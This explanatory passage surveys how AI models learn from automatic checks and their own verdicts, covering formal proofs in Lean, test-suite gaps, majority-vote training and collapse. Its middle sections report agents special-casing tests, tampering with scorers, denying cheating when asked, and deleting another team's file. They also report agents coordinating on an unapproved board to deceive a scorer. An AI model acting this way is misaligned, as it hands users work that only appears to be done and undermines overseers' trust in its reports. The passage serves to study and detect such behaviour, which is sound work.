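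Automatic feedback therefore produced most of the reasoning ability, and people gave feedback on qualities the rules didn't measure. A shop that trained a model only on refund amounts should similarly expect it to calculate refunds accurately but not necessarily to reply politely.

### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still needed a large stock of questions with answers, roughly 208,000 judging by the number of training steps and passes through the data. *Absolute Zero* (2025) needs no such stock. A single model invents small programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a code executor, software that runs a program and reports the result, supplies the correct answers.

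Suppose the model writes a program that doubles every number in a list and drops any result above 10, and proposes the input [3, 4, 7]. The executor runs the program and gets [6, 8]. The model can then work on one of three tasks. It can work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces [6, 8], or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The second task may have more than one right answer. Here [3, 4] also works, which the executor can confirm by running the program on it.

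The model earns a reward for solving tasks and another for proposing useful ones:

reward for proposing = 1 − average success rate, or 0 if no attempt succeeds

A task that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts gets a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves gets 0. The loop can thus find problems of the right difficulty on its own and make them harder as the model improves.

The resulting 7-billion-weight models used no outside training problems, but *Absolute Zero* reports that they had better overall results in coding and mathematics than earlier models trained on collections chosen by people. One of those earlier models, PRIME-Zero, had learned from 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 coding problems.

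"Zero data" needs some qualification, because the models started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people chose the programming language, the kinds of task and the rewards. The executor can check only whether an answer is right, not whether the task was worth setting. It also couldn't settle whether an occasional crackle is a fault, however long the shop let a model practise on lists of numbers.

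### Proofs that nobody has read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that if P ≠ NP, as most researchers assume, no efficient algorithm can approximate a wide range of optimisation problems even slightly better than the standard methods do.

The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for years, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help, with confusing citations and a strange new construction at its centre. The proof had already passed Lean's check, but one of the people best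 qualified to review it could not yet have given useful feedback on the argument.

Some proofs are now too long for anyone to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported in November that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

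#### What Lean guarantees

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how ugly it is.

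The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what somebody meant. Suppose the shop wants a proof that the restocking fee can never push a refund below zero. A programmer enters the price and the fee as natural numbers (whole numbers from 0 upwards) and states the theorem in Lean that price minus fee is at least 0. Lean accepts a one-line proof. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem therefore holds even when the fee is larger than the price, and the proof, though valid, doesn't rule out a negative refund.

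Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another result from the October release, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. The paper runs to 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematics library, which leaves little room for a mistake. A statement needs more careful reading if it relies on new definitions written by the same model as the proof.

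This checking has lagged behind the proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. A month after the release, nobody had run these tests systematically in many cases.

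Lean's acceptance of a formal proof also does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between proving a theorem formally and translating a written argument faithfully. The first requires only that Lean accept the result, with no extra axioms and no use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A model can meet that standard while changing the argument. Bastounis and colleagues find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof, or reuse a step of it, has to check it separately.

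They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because the result concerns all possible texts, two specialists can still agree about a particular nine-line passage.

#### Faults in the checker

The kernel is software and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), a post by Lean's creator, reports that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs and links to two accounts of them from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them.

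One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a fault, so the developers also translated con-leche into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault. Every kernel would still accept a badly chosen statement.

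The early corrections to OpenAI's collection are weak evidence that formal checking helps. About 45% of its 722 papers came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI had withdrawn by mid-November, because of a sign error, had none. With only three withdrawals, this would happen by chance about one time in six if they were unrelated to Lean. The stronger reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel verifies every step.

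### When the tests cover only part of the job

When a theorem is stated correctly and Lean accepts its proof, Lean has confirmed everything the mathematician asked it to check. Most software tests check only part of what a project's maintainers want. They run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results, but maintainers also want readable, documented code that follows the project's conventions.

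METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with manual review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and its code passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged, meaning added to the project's code, as they stood.

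Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had faults in the documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task.

The sample has only four submissions. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were good enough, all four would be bad about one time in sixteen. METR's own staff judged them, and both projects have unusually high standards.

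The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular collection of real problems from software projects, with automatic tests. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

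The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, even though someone had once thought them good enough, so METR scaled the models' results by that rate. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time gets a score of 50%, because 34 is half of 68. Even on this more generous measure, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the models' scores from maintainers were about 24 points below their scores from the tests.

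Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring a project's standards. Other rejected changes had passed the tests even though they broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. The tests rarely failed a valid change. Maintainers reviewed a sample of failed changes covering 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

METR cautions that the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, so better prompting might close much of the gap. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models would probably do better. METR also found that maintainers' verdicts were improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that trend is shaky and mostly disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best when released.

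*Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) gives another reason to be wary of the test scores. It notes that OpenAI itself argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had become a poor measure of leading models, partly because of its test design and partly because its problems had leaked into training data.

Because of this gap, a model in training gets full reward for code that reviewers would send back half the time. The training does not favor readable solutions, since tidy and tangled fixes both receive a reward of 1.

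### Cheating the tests

An incomplete test also lets a model pass without doing the task. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent for a program that calculates refunds and provides three test orders. The agent could write code that recognises those three orders and returns $80, $45 and $12.50. The program would pass every test but couldn't calculate the refund for any other order. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

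Training can strengthen the habit of special-casing tests. If 2 of 16 attempts solve a problem honestly, 2 special-case the tests and 12 fail, the four that pass get equal credit. When cheating is easier than solving the problem, more of the passing attempts will be cheats, and the model will learn to cheat faster than it learns the task.

Finished models still cheat, and how often they do varies widely by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from the same test, reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

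| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Each scenario ran only five times, so the exact order of the best models means little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the true rate could be from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance.

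A low cheating rate in one test may not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any others do it. A developer could easily write that instruction without intending to encourage cheating. The shop should therefore measure cheating on its own tasks, with its own wording, rather than rely on a published rate.

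Asking a model whether it cheated is also unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated on some of the tasks, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A fault in the marking rules could therefore affect a model's conduct on tasks unrelated to the original test.

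### How far better checks can go

Improving the tests often solves the problem. In 2025, METR kept its tests hidden from the agent and found no special-casing. Ordinary software can also easily catch some of the faults METR found by hand, by detecting bad formatting and measuring how much of a program its tests exercise. The shop can generate hundreds of new orders for each trial of the refund program, so that memorizing three answers doesn't help.

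A team can also make cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in a set of programming tasks, each with an automatic alarm. Human readers and model judges can miss a cheat, but the alarm goes off whenever an agent uses the loophole. The alarms therefore give a dependable measure of how often agents use the planted loopholes, though not unknown ones.

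The main limit on this approach is loopholes that test designers don't foresee. Even with hidden tests, some of METR's agents found the original developer's solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. METR noticed this while reading the runs and discarded the affected ones. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test.

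Penalising detected cheats can backfire during training. If a detector catches 8 of every 10 programs that special-case the tests, the other 2 still earn full reward, and the algorithm makes undetected cheats more likely. The detected rate then falls, so the penalty appears to have worked.

Even without any training, rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. In Vaid's experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. On a new problem with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. A team that runs several agents should therefore delete rejected cheats from anything the other agents can read.

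Some qualities are hard for any program to measure. Software can confirm that documentation exists, but deciding whether a new developer would understand it takes judgment. A team can leave that decision to a model judge, which brings back the errors and biases of such judges, or to a person, which means the feedback is no longer fully automatic. For proofs, the corresponding step is reading the formal statement, which is short enough for a person to review at little cost.

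### Warning signs

The team that runs a closed loop can detect most of these problems by reading a small random sample of the outputs that passed and looking especially for three signs.

- **The score rises and audited quality doesn't.** Suppose the refund program's pass rate goes from 60% to 85% over a month of training, while the share of passing outputs that a reviewer considers sound falls from 90% to 70%. Sound outputs have gone from 54% of the total to about 60%, so a gain of 25 points is really a gain of 6. The team can see this only if somebody audits at the start as well as at the end.
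- **Test answers appear in the work.** Examples are an order number from the test set, a table of expected results, or a rule that applies to a single input. Changes to the test files or the scoring program belong here too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 45 user reports of test tampering among 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. These are unverified and can't give a rate, but they show that users do come across it in everyday work. The simplest test is to change the input slightly and run the program again.
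- **A hard problem has an oddly short solution.** Three lines of code where other attempts needed sixty may be a clever idea or may be a lookup table. In Lean, a one-line proof of a difficult theorem usually means that the formal statement is easier than the one somebody had in mind, as with the refund that could never fall below zero. Short solutions are quick to read, so the reviewer can start with them.

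## Feedback from the model to itself

In some methods, the model judges its own outputs without an outside check such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. The shop would then need only old refund requests, without the settled amounts. There is a good deal of evidence that this works up to a point, despite a simple argument that it can't.

### The information argument

The argument has four steps:

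1. When a model trains on its own outputs and its own verdicts, everything it learns about which answers are right comes from the model itself.
2. Reworking what a model already contains can't create information about anything outside it.
3. So the trained model has no more information about the task than it started with.
4. Correcting an error the model doesn't recognise takes information it lacks, so those errors remain.

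Step 2 is a version of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a model rewards its own most common answer, the reward contains no more information about which samples are right than the samples themselves do.

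This argument is hard to answer in the case of the headphones. The owner has decided that an occasional crackle is a fault, but the assistant's weights don't record that decision, so the assistant can't discover it however often it rereads its $72 refund.

Mathematics is different because the question determines the answer. Anyone who can multiply has all the information needed to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but most people would take a while to find 83 and 97. Information theory ignores how long a calculation takes, so Step 3 can be true even of a model that solves many more problems after training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) give this reply in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, where they describe self-improvement as making knowledge already in the model easier to access.

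Step 4 still stands, and how much it rules out depends on how many of its own errors a model can recognise.

### When judging is easier than answering

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. If a model is similarly better at judging answers than at producing them, it can write many answers, keep the ones it judges best and train on those. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the generation-verification gap. When the model simply discards the outputs it judges wrong, the definition is

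gap = accuracy of the outputs the model keeps − accuracy of all its outputs

Suppose the assistant gets 60 of 100 refunds right (the numbers are invented). When the shop asks it to check them, it passes 54 of the 60 right ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 it keeps, 73% are right, compared with 60% of the original 100, so the gap is 13 points. If it had passed 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero, and training on the refunds it kept would not push it towards better ones.

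Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH from models of several families. The smallest models got a fair number of answers right, but judging their own answers did not improve their results, and sometimes worsened them, with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. Among larger models, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computing power used in pre-training, at least when the model reasoned before giving a mark. Most models gained nothing on questions that depend on retrieving a fact, which makes sense because a model that can't recall a date has little to check an answer against.

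Repeating the cycle brought diminishing returns. The gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at the same rate for large and small models, and the answers became less varied. By then the model could no longer distinguish its remaining errors from its correct answers, as step 4 describes.

Huang, Block and colleagues describe the same process as sharpening. They start from a self-reward, which is any score the model can give an answer without outside help, such as its confidence or its verdict as a judge. Sharpening is any process that moves the model towards answers with a high self-reward:

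sharpened answer to question x ≈ the answer y with the highest self-reward(y, given x)

Their simplest self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A model needs training to produce its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts with "The" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time it starts with "Since" and then continues the same way in 90% of cases, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with "The" and misses the 36% answer.

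In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 answers and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This often beat choosing the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning on answers selected this way also raised scores. The method works only if the probable answers tend to be right and the model produces right answers often enough for one to appear among the samples. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 50 samples will include a correct solution only about 5% of the time.

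### Asking a model to correct itself

One way to use a model's own judgment without training is to ask it to review its answer and then answer again. Several early papers reported large gains from this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of those gains came from using the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. They repeated the tests without the key, a setting they call intrinsic self-correction.

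| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds without the key | Up to two rounds, key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

On the school problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. The answer key prevents this damage. On the common-sense questions, which have five options, the key also helps a model reach the right answer by guessing. A model that guessed again whenever the key showed it was wrong, never repeating an option, would go from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, so guessing could account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain.

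Other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the revision prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. If the shop finds that "check whether the customer reported a fault" improves the second answer, it should try adding that instruction to the first prompt.

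A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to correct itself (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Before this training, the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of MATH problems on its first attempt. When they told it that there might be an error and asked for a new solution, it corrected its answers to 4.6% of the problems but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%, so its accuracy fell to 41.4%.

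The first attempt was to fine-tune the model on its own successful corrections. The model still made more answers wrong than it corrected, probably because every training example showed an answer that needed changing. Adding examples of correct answers left unchanged made the model very reluctant to change anything.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. Without this stage, the model tends to give its best answer on the first attempt and then repeat it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. On MATH, self-correction went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by about 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points.

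SCoRe trains on the model's own outputs, but it computes the reward by comparing the model's answers with reference answers, so training uses outside information throughout. The finished model corrects itself without reference answers. This supports the idea that training can make a model do reliably what it otherwise does only occasionally, and it doesn't contradict the information argument.

By 2025, models could learn to check their work without a training scheme designed to teach it, as R1-Zero did. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to current reasoning models. But R1-Zero, too, learned to do this by training against an answer key, on problems with definite answers. A shop that wants its assistant to recheck borderline faults should test it on labelled refunds and count how many wrong decisions it corrects and how many correct ones it changes to wrong.

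### Principles, marks and votes

In reinforcement learning, the model's own judgments can also serve as the reward. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts with a short list of principles that people wrote in ordinary language. The model criticises and rewrites its answers using these principles, then trains on the revisions. Next, it compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices become the training data for a reward model.

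The principles are information from outside the model, and a single sentence in them can affect thousands of verdicts. If the owner wrote "an occasional fault is still a fault", the assistant could apply that to crackles, flickering lamps and kettles that sometimes fail to switch off. But it couldn't supply a principle the owner forgot, such as what to do about a missing charging cable.

Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method from 2024, uses one model as both writer and judge. The model writes several answers to each request and scores them against a written rubric. The best and worst answers become a preference pair for training, and the improved model then writes and scores the next batch. This can improve the model's judging as well as its writing, but any bias toward long answers or its own mistakes becomes part of the reward.

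This kind of loop is most likely to work where checking is easy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a number puzzle called Countdown, which involves tasks such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). They used the model's own yes-or-no verdict on its answers as the reward. After about 200 steps the verdicts became less accurate, as the model found wrong answers that its own check accepted. Their accuracy then partly recovered, and the model's true score kept rising. A model with 1.7 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions, went from just over 60% to over 80%. The version without that training improved with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

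Majority voting also removes the need for a judge. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, and its most common answer is used as the answer key. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without their correct answers.

The majority vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. If the right answer appears in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a large enough vote will nearly always be right, and training on it can make single attempts almost as accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a larger gain from TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, training raised the accuracy of the model's majority vote from 66.4% to 85.2%, and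 its single attempts became more accurate than the vote had been before training.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a question appears in 30% of samples and one wrong answer in 45%, with the rest scattered across other answers. In a typical group of 16, about 5 attempts are right, 7 give the popular wrong answer and 4 give something else, so the vote picks the popular wrong answer. Under the formula used to train DeepSeek-R1, each of those 7 attempts gets an advantage of about +1.13, and each of the other 9, including the 5 right ones, gets about −0.88.

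In a group this small, the right answer still wins the vote by luck about 20% of the time. With 64 samples it wins only about 7% of the time, so extra samples make the outcome worse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the luck of a small sample, which more sampling corrects, from what it calls population-majority bias, where the model's most common answer is wrong and more sampling does not help.

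Each round then strengthens the next. In a simplified version of the training, He and colleagues show that a full update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by a constant, which depends on how far the training lets the model move:

new share = k × share ÷ (k × share + 1 − share), with k greater than 1

If k is 1.5 (an invented value), the wrong answer's share grows from 45% to 55%, 65%, 73%, 81% and 86% over five rounds, while the right answer's share shrinks from 30% to about 8%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. But as long as the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more common, its share approaches 100%, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

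Experiments on single problems fit this pattern. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more confident in its initial answer.

A tool can break the cycle by supplying outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a case where checking with a tool overturns the popular wrong answer.

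Wilson and colleagues offer a different reply, which doesn't need a tool. Training adds up the updates from hundreds of questions and applies them to the same weights. At the batch sizes they tested, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong votes can do harm if they push in the same direction.

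In the shop, one vote might be wrong because the assistant misread a date and another because it overlooked a crackle. Those errors push the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the correct votes tend to push the same way. But if the assistant wrongly applies the electronics fee to phone cases, its votes on phone cases will all be wrong in the same way, and those errors add up.

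To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted some of the rewards based on the true answers. They then measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine was about 1. When they flipped 20% by a single rule based on the length of the answer, it fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was −0.13. Like the random flips, majority votes gave a cosine of about 1 on all five models they measured.

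This also explains how voting can help a model solve problems where its vote was initially wrong. The starting model's most common answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training on votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. The runs were short and all used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Wilson and colleagues expect training on votes to fail on widespread misconceptions, or when the model sees the same questions so often that errors accumulate.

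### Early gains and later collapse

Training can go wrong in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority answer from its own 32 attempts at each problem. At its best, the model roughly doubled its starting score on competition problems outside its training set. On two of the three training sets, it roughly matched a model trained on true answers.

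The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. On these, the model reached about 75% of the other model's final score, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then got much worse. It also got much worse when trained for longer on the MATH problems.

The model's reward jumped when its accuracy collapsed. The reward measures how well the model's answers agree with each other, and the surest way to maximize agreement is to give the same answer to every question. Late in training, the model produced nearly random tokens followed by one fixed answer. A refund assistant graded by its own vote would get a perfect score for paying everyone $20.

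The collapse is sometimes hard to see. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models whose reasoning stays largely orderly while they insert the same kind of self-consistent wrong answer at the end. A reviewer who skimmed the steps could easily miss this, though they would notice random tokens at a glance.

Better settings seem only to delay the problem. He and colleagues compared five ways of rewarding a model for its own agreement or confidence, and tuned four settings. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding average certainty led to repetition. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that all but one of the models it tested failed in long training on such rewards. The exception,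 a small mathematics model, stayed stable on mathematics problems when votes set the reward, but collapsed when it was rewarded for confidence.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stop early. They held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when the score on those peaked. This kept nearly all of the gain.
- Take all the votes from the starting model, so that the labels can't drift along with the model. Training stayed stable and the results were comparable. Wilson and colleagues found a cost, however: such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave the model much less of the useful update.
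- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing those where the model's attempts agreed most needs no answer key, and it delayed the collapse considerably.

Early stopping is the simplest option for a shop, and people have to decide only a small set of refunds. The team keeps those refunds out of the training data and uses them to see when the model's verdicts have stopped being useful.

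Training on small sets also seems to avoid collapse. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse within 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more did. The researchers think that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. They also trained a model on 32 problems on which nearly all of its votes were wrong. Its scores on competition problems still improved, although the training was rewarding wrong answers, so the model may be learning from something other than the reward.

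### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with progressively worse rewards, the last of which was decided by a coin flip for each attempt. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of MATH-500 problems correctly.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
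| Only a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something already in the model. Part of it was a habit of reasoning in Python code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, and it was right roughly twice as often with code as without. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers' own page, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the questions raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

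Shao and colleagues attribute the ability of random rewards to strengthen a model's habits to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model. Random rewards push each attempt up as often as down, but clipping adds a slight push towards whatever the model was already likely to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains depended on chance.

Others suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen did this for none of the problems in a newer set. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable,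 and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

Researchers still disagree about why spurious rewards improve performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data was free of the contamination that would allow such shortcuts, and that random rewards with clipping mainly make the model's outputs less varied. Either way, the gains come from what the model learned in pre-training.

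This weakens many claims of self-improvement. A model's score could rise by 20 points after training on its own verdicts even if it learned nothing from them, because random rewards can raise scores nearly as much. In Shao and colleagues' table, majority-vote rewards beat random ones by less than 6 points. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family and sometimes harmed them. TTRL similarly produced strong gains on Qwen models and often none on others. Shafayat and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they reported doubled scores, so almost any reward could have produced some of that improvement.

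The measurements by Wilson and colleagues are more reliable because they included a random reward for comparison. The random reward gave updates in no consistent direction, whereas the votes matched the true answers closely. So votes carry information about which answers are right, but a higher score after training doesn't prove that they do. A convincing test would also train the same model with random rewards, repeat the experiment on a model from another family, and use problems written after both models were trained.

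A shop benefits from a better assistant even if the model already had the underlying ability. But if the improvement comes from an existing behavior, adding a line to the prompt may produce most of it for far less money.

### Training on model-written data

Model collapse usually means a gradual decline, slower than the sudden failures in reinforcement learning. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024 for models that learn to imitate text written by earlier models. Each generation reproduces common material well but loses some of the rare material, so the next generation can't learn it.

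Suppose 2 of the shop's 1,000 saved refunds involve a gift returned without an order number. The shop trains a model on all 1,000, has it write 1,000 new examples, trains the next model on only those, and keeps repeating this. Even if every model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly, the chance that the first new batch contains no such refunds is about 13% (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance that they have disappeared after five rounds is over 50%, and once they disappear, they can't return.

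Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the damage depends on discarding the old data. If each generation trains on the original human data plus everything written since, performance stops getting worse. In the example, the two gift returns would remain in every training set, but their share would shrink as synthetic examples accumulated.

Keeping real data protects the rare cases but doesn't correct false labels. If the models keep writing examples in which a phone case carries the electronics fee, those examples will accumulate too. Shafayat and colleagues note that it is still unclear how far findings about this kind of collapse apply to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards rather than directly imitating its own text. Either way, the shop should keep its human-checked refunds in the training set and mark which examples a model wrote, so that it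 can remove any that turn out to be wrong.

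## What review costs and where to spend it

Even a model that trains mostly on its own verdicts needs some cases that people have settled, and somebody has to pay those people. The cost of a batch of labels is roughly

cost = items × reviews per item × minutes per review ÷ 60 × hourly pay + setup + adjudication

Setup covers writing the guidelines, choosing reviewers, running the pilot and preparing the review tool. Adjudication is the time a senior person spends on cases the reviewers can't settle.

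Suppose a team wants verdicts on 5,000 solutions to mathematics problems (the numbers are invented). Two reviewers read each solution, and a third reads the 15% on which they disagree, which makes 2.15 reviews per solution. At 6 minutes a review and $60 an hour, that comes to

5,000 × 2.15 × 6 ÷ 60 = 1,075 hours, and 1,075 × $60 = $64,500

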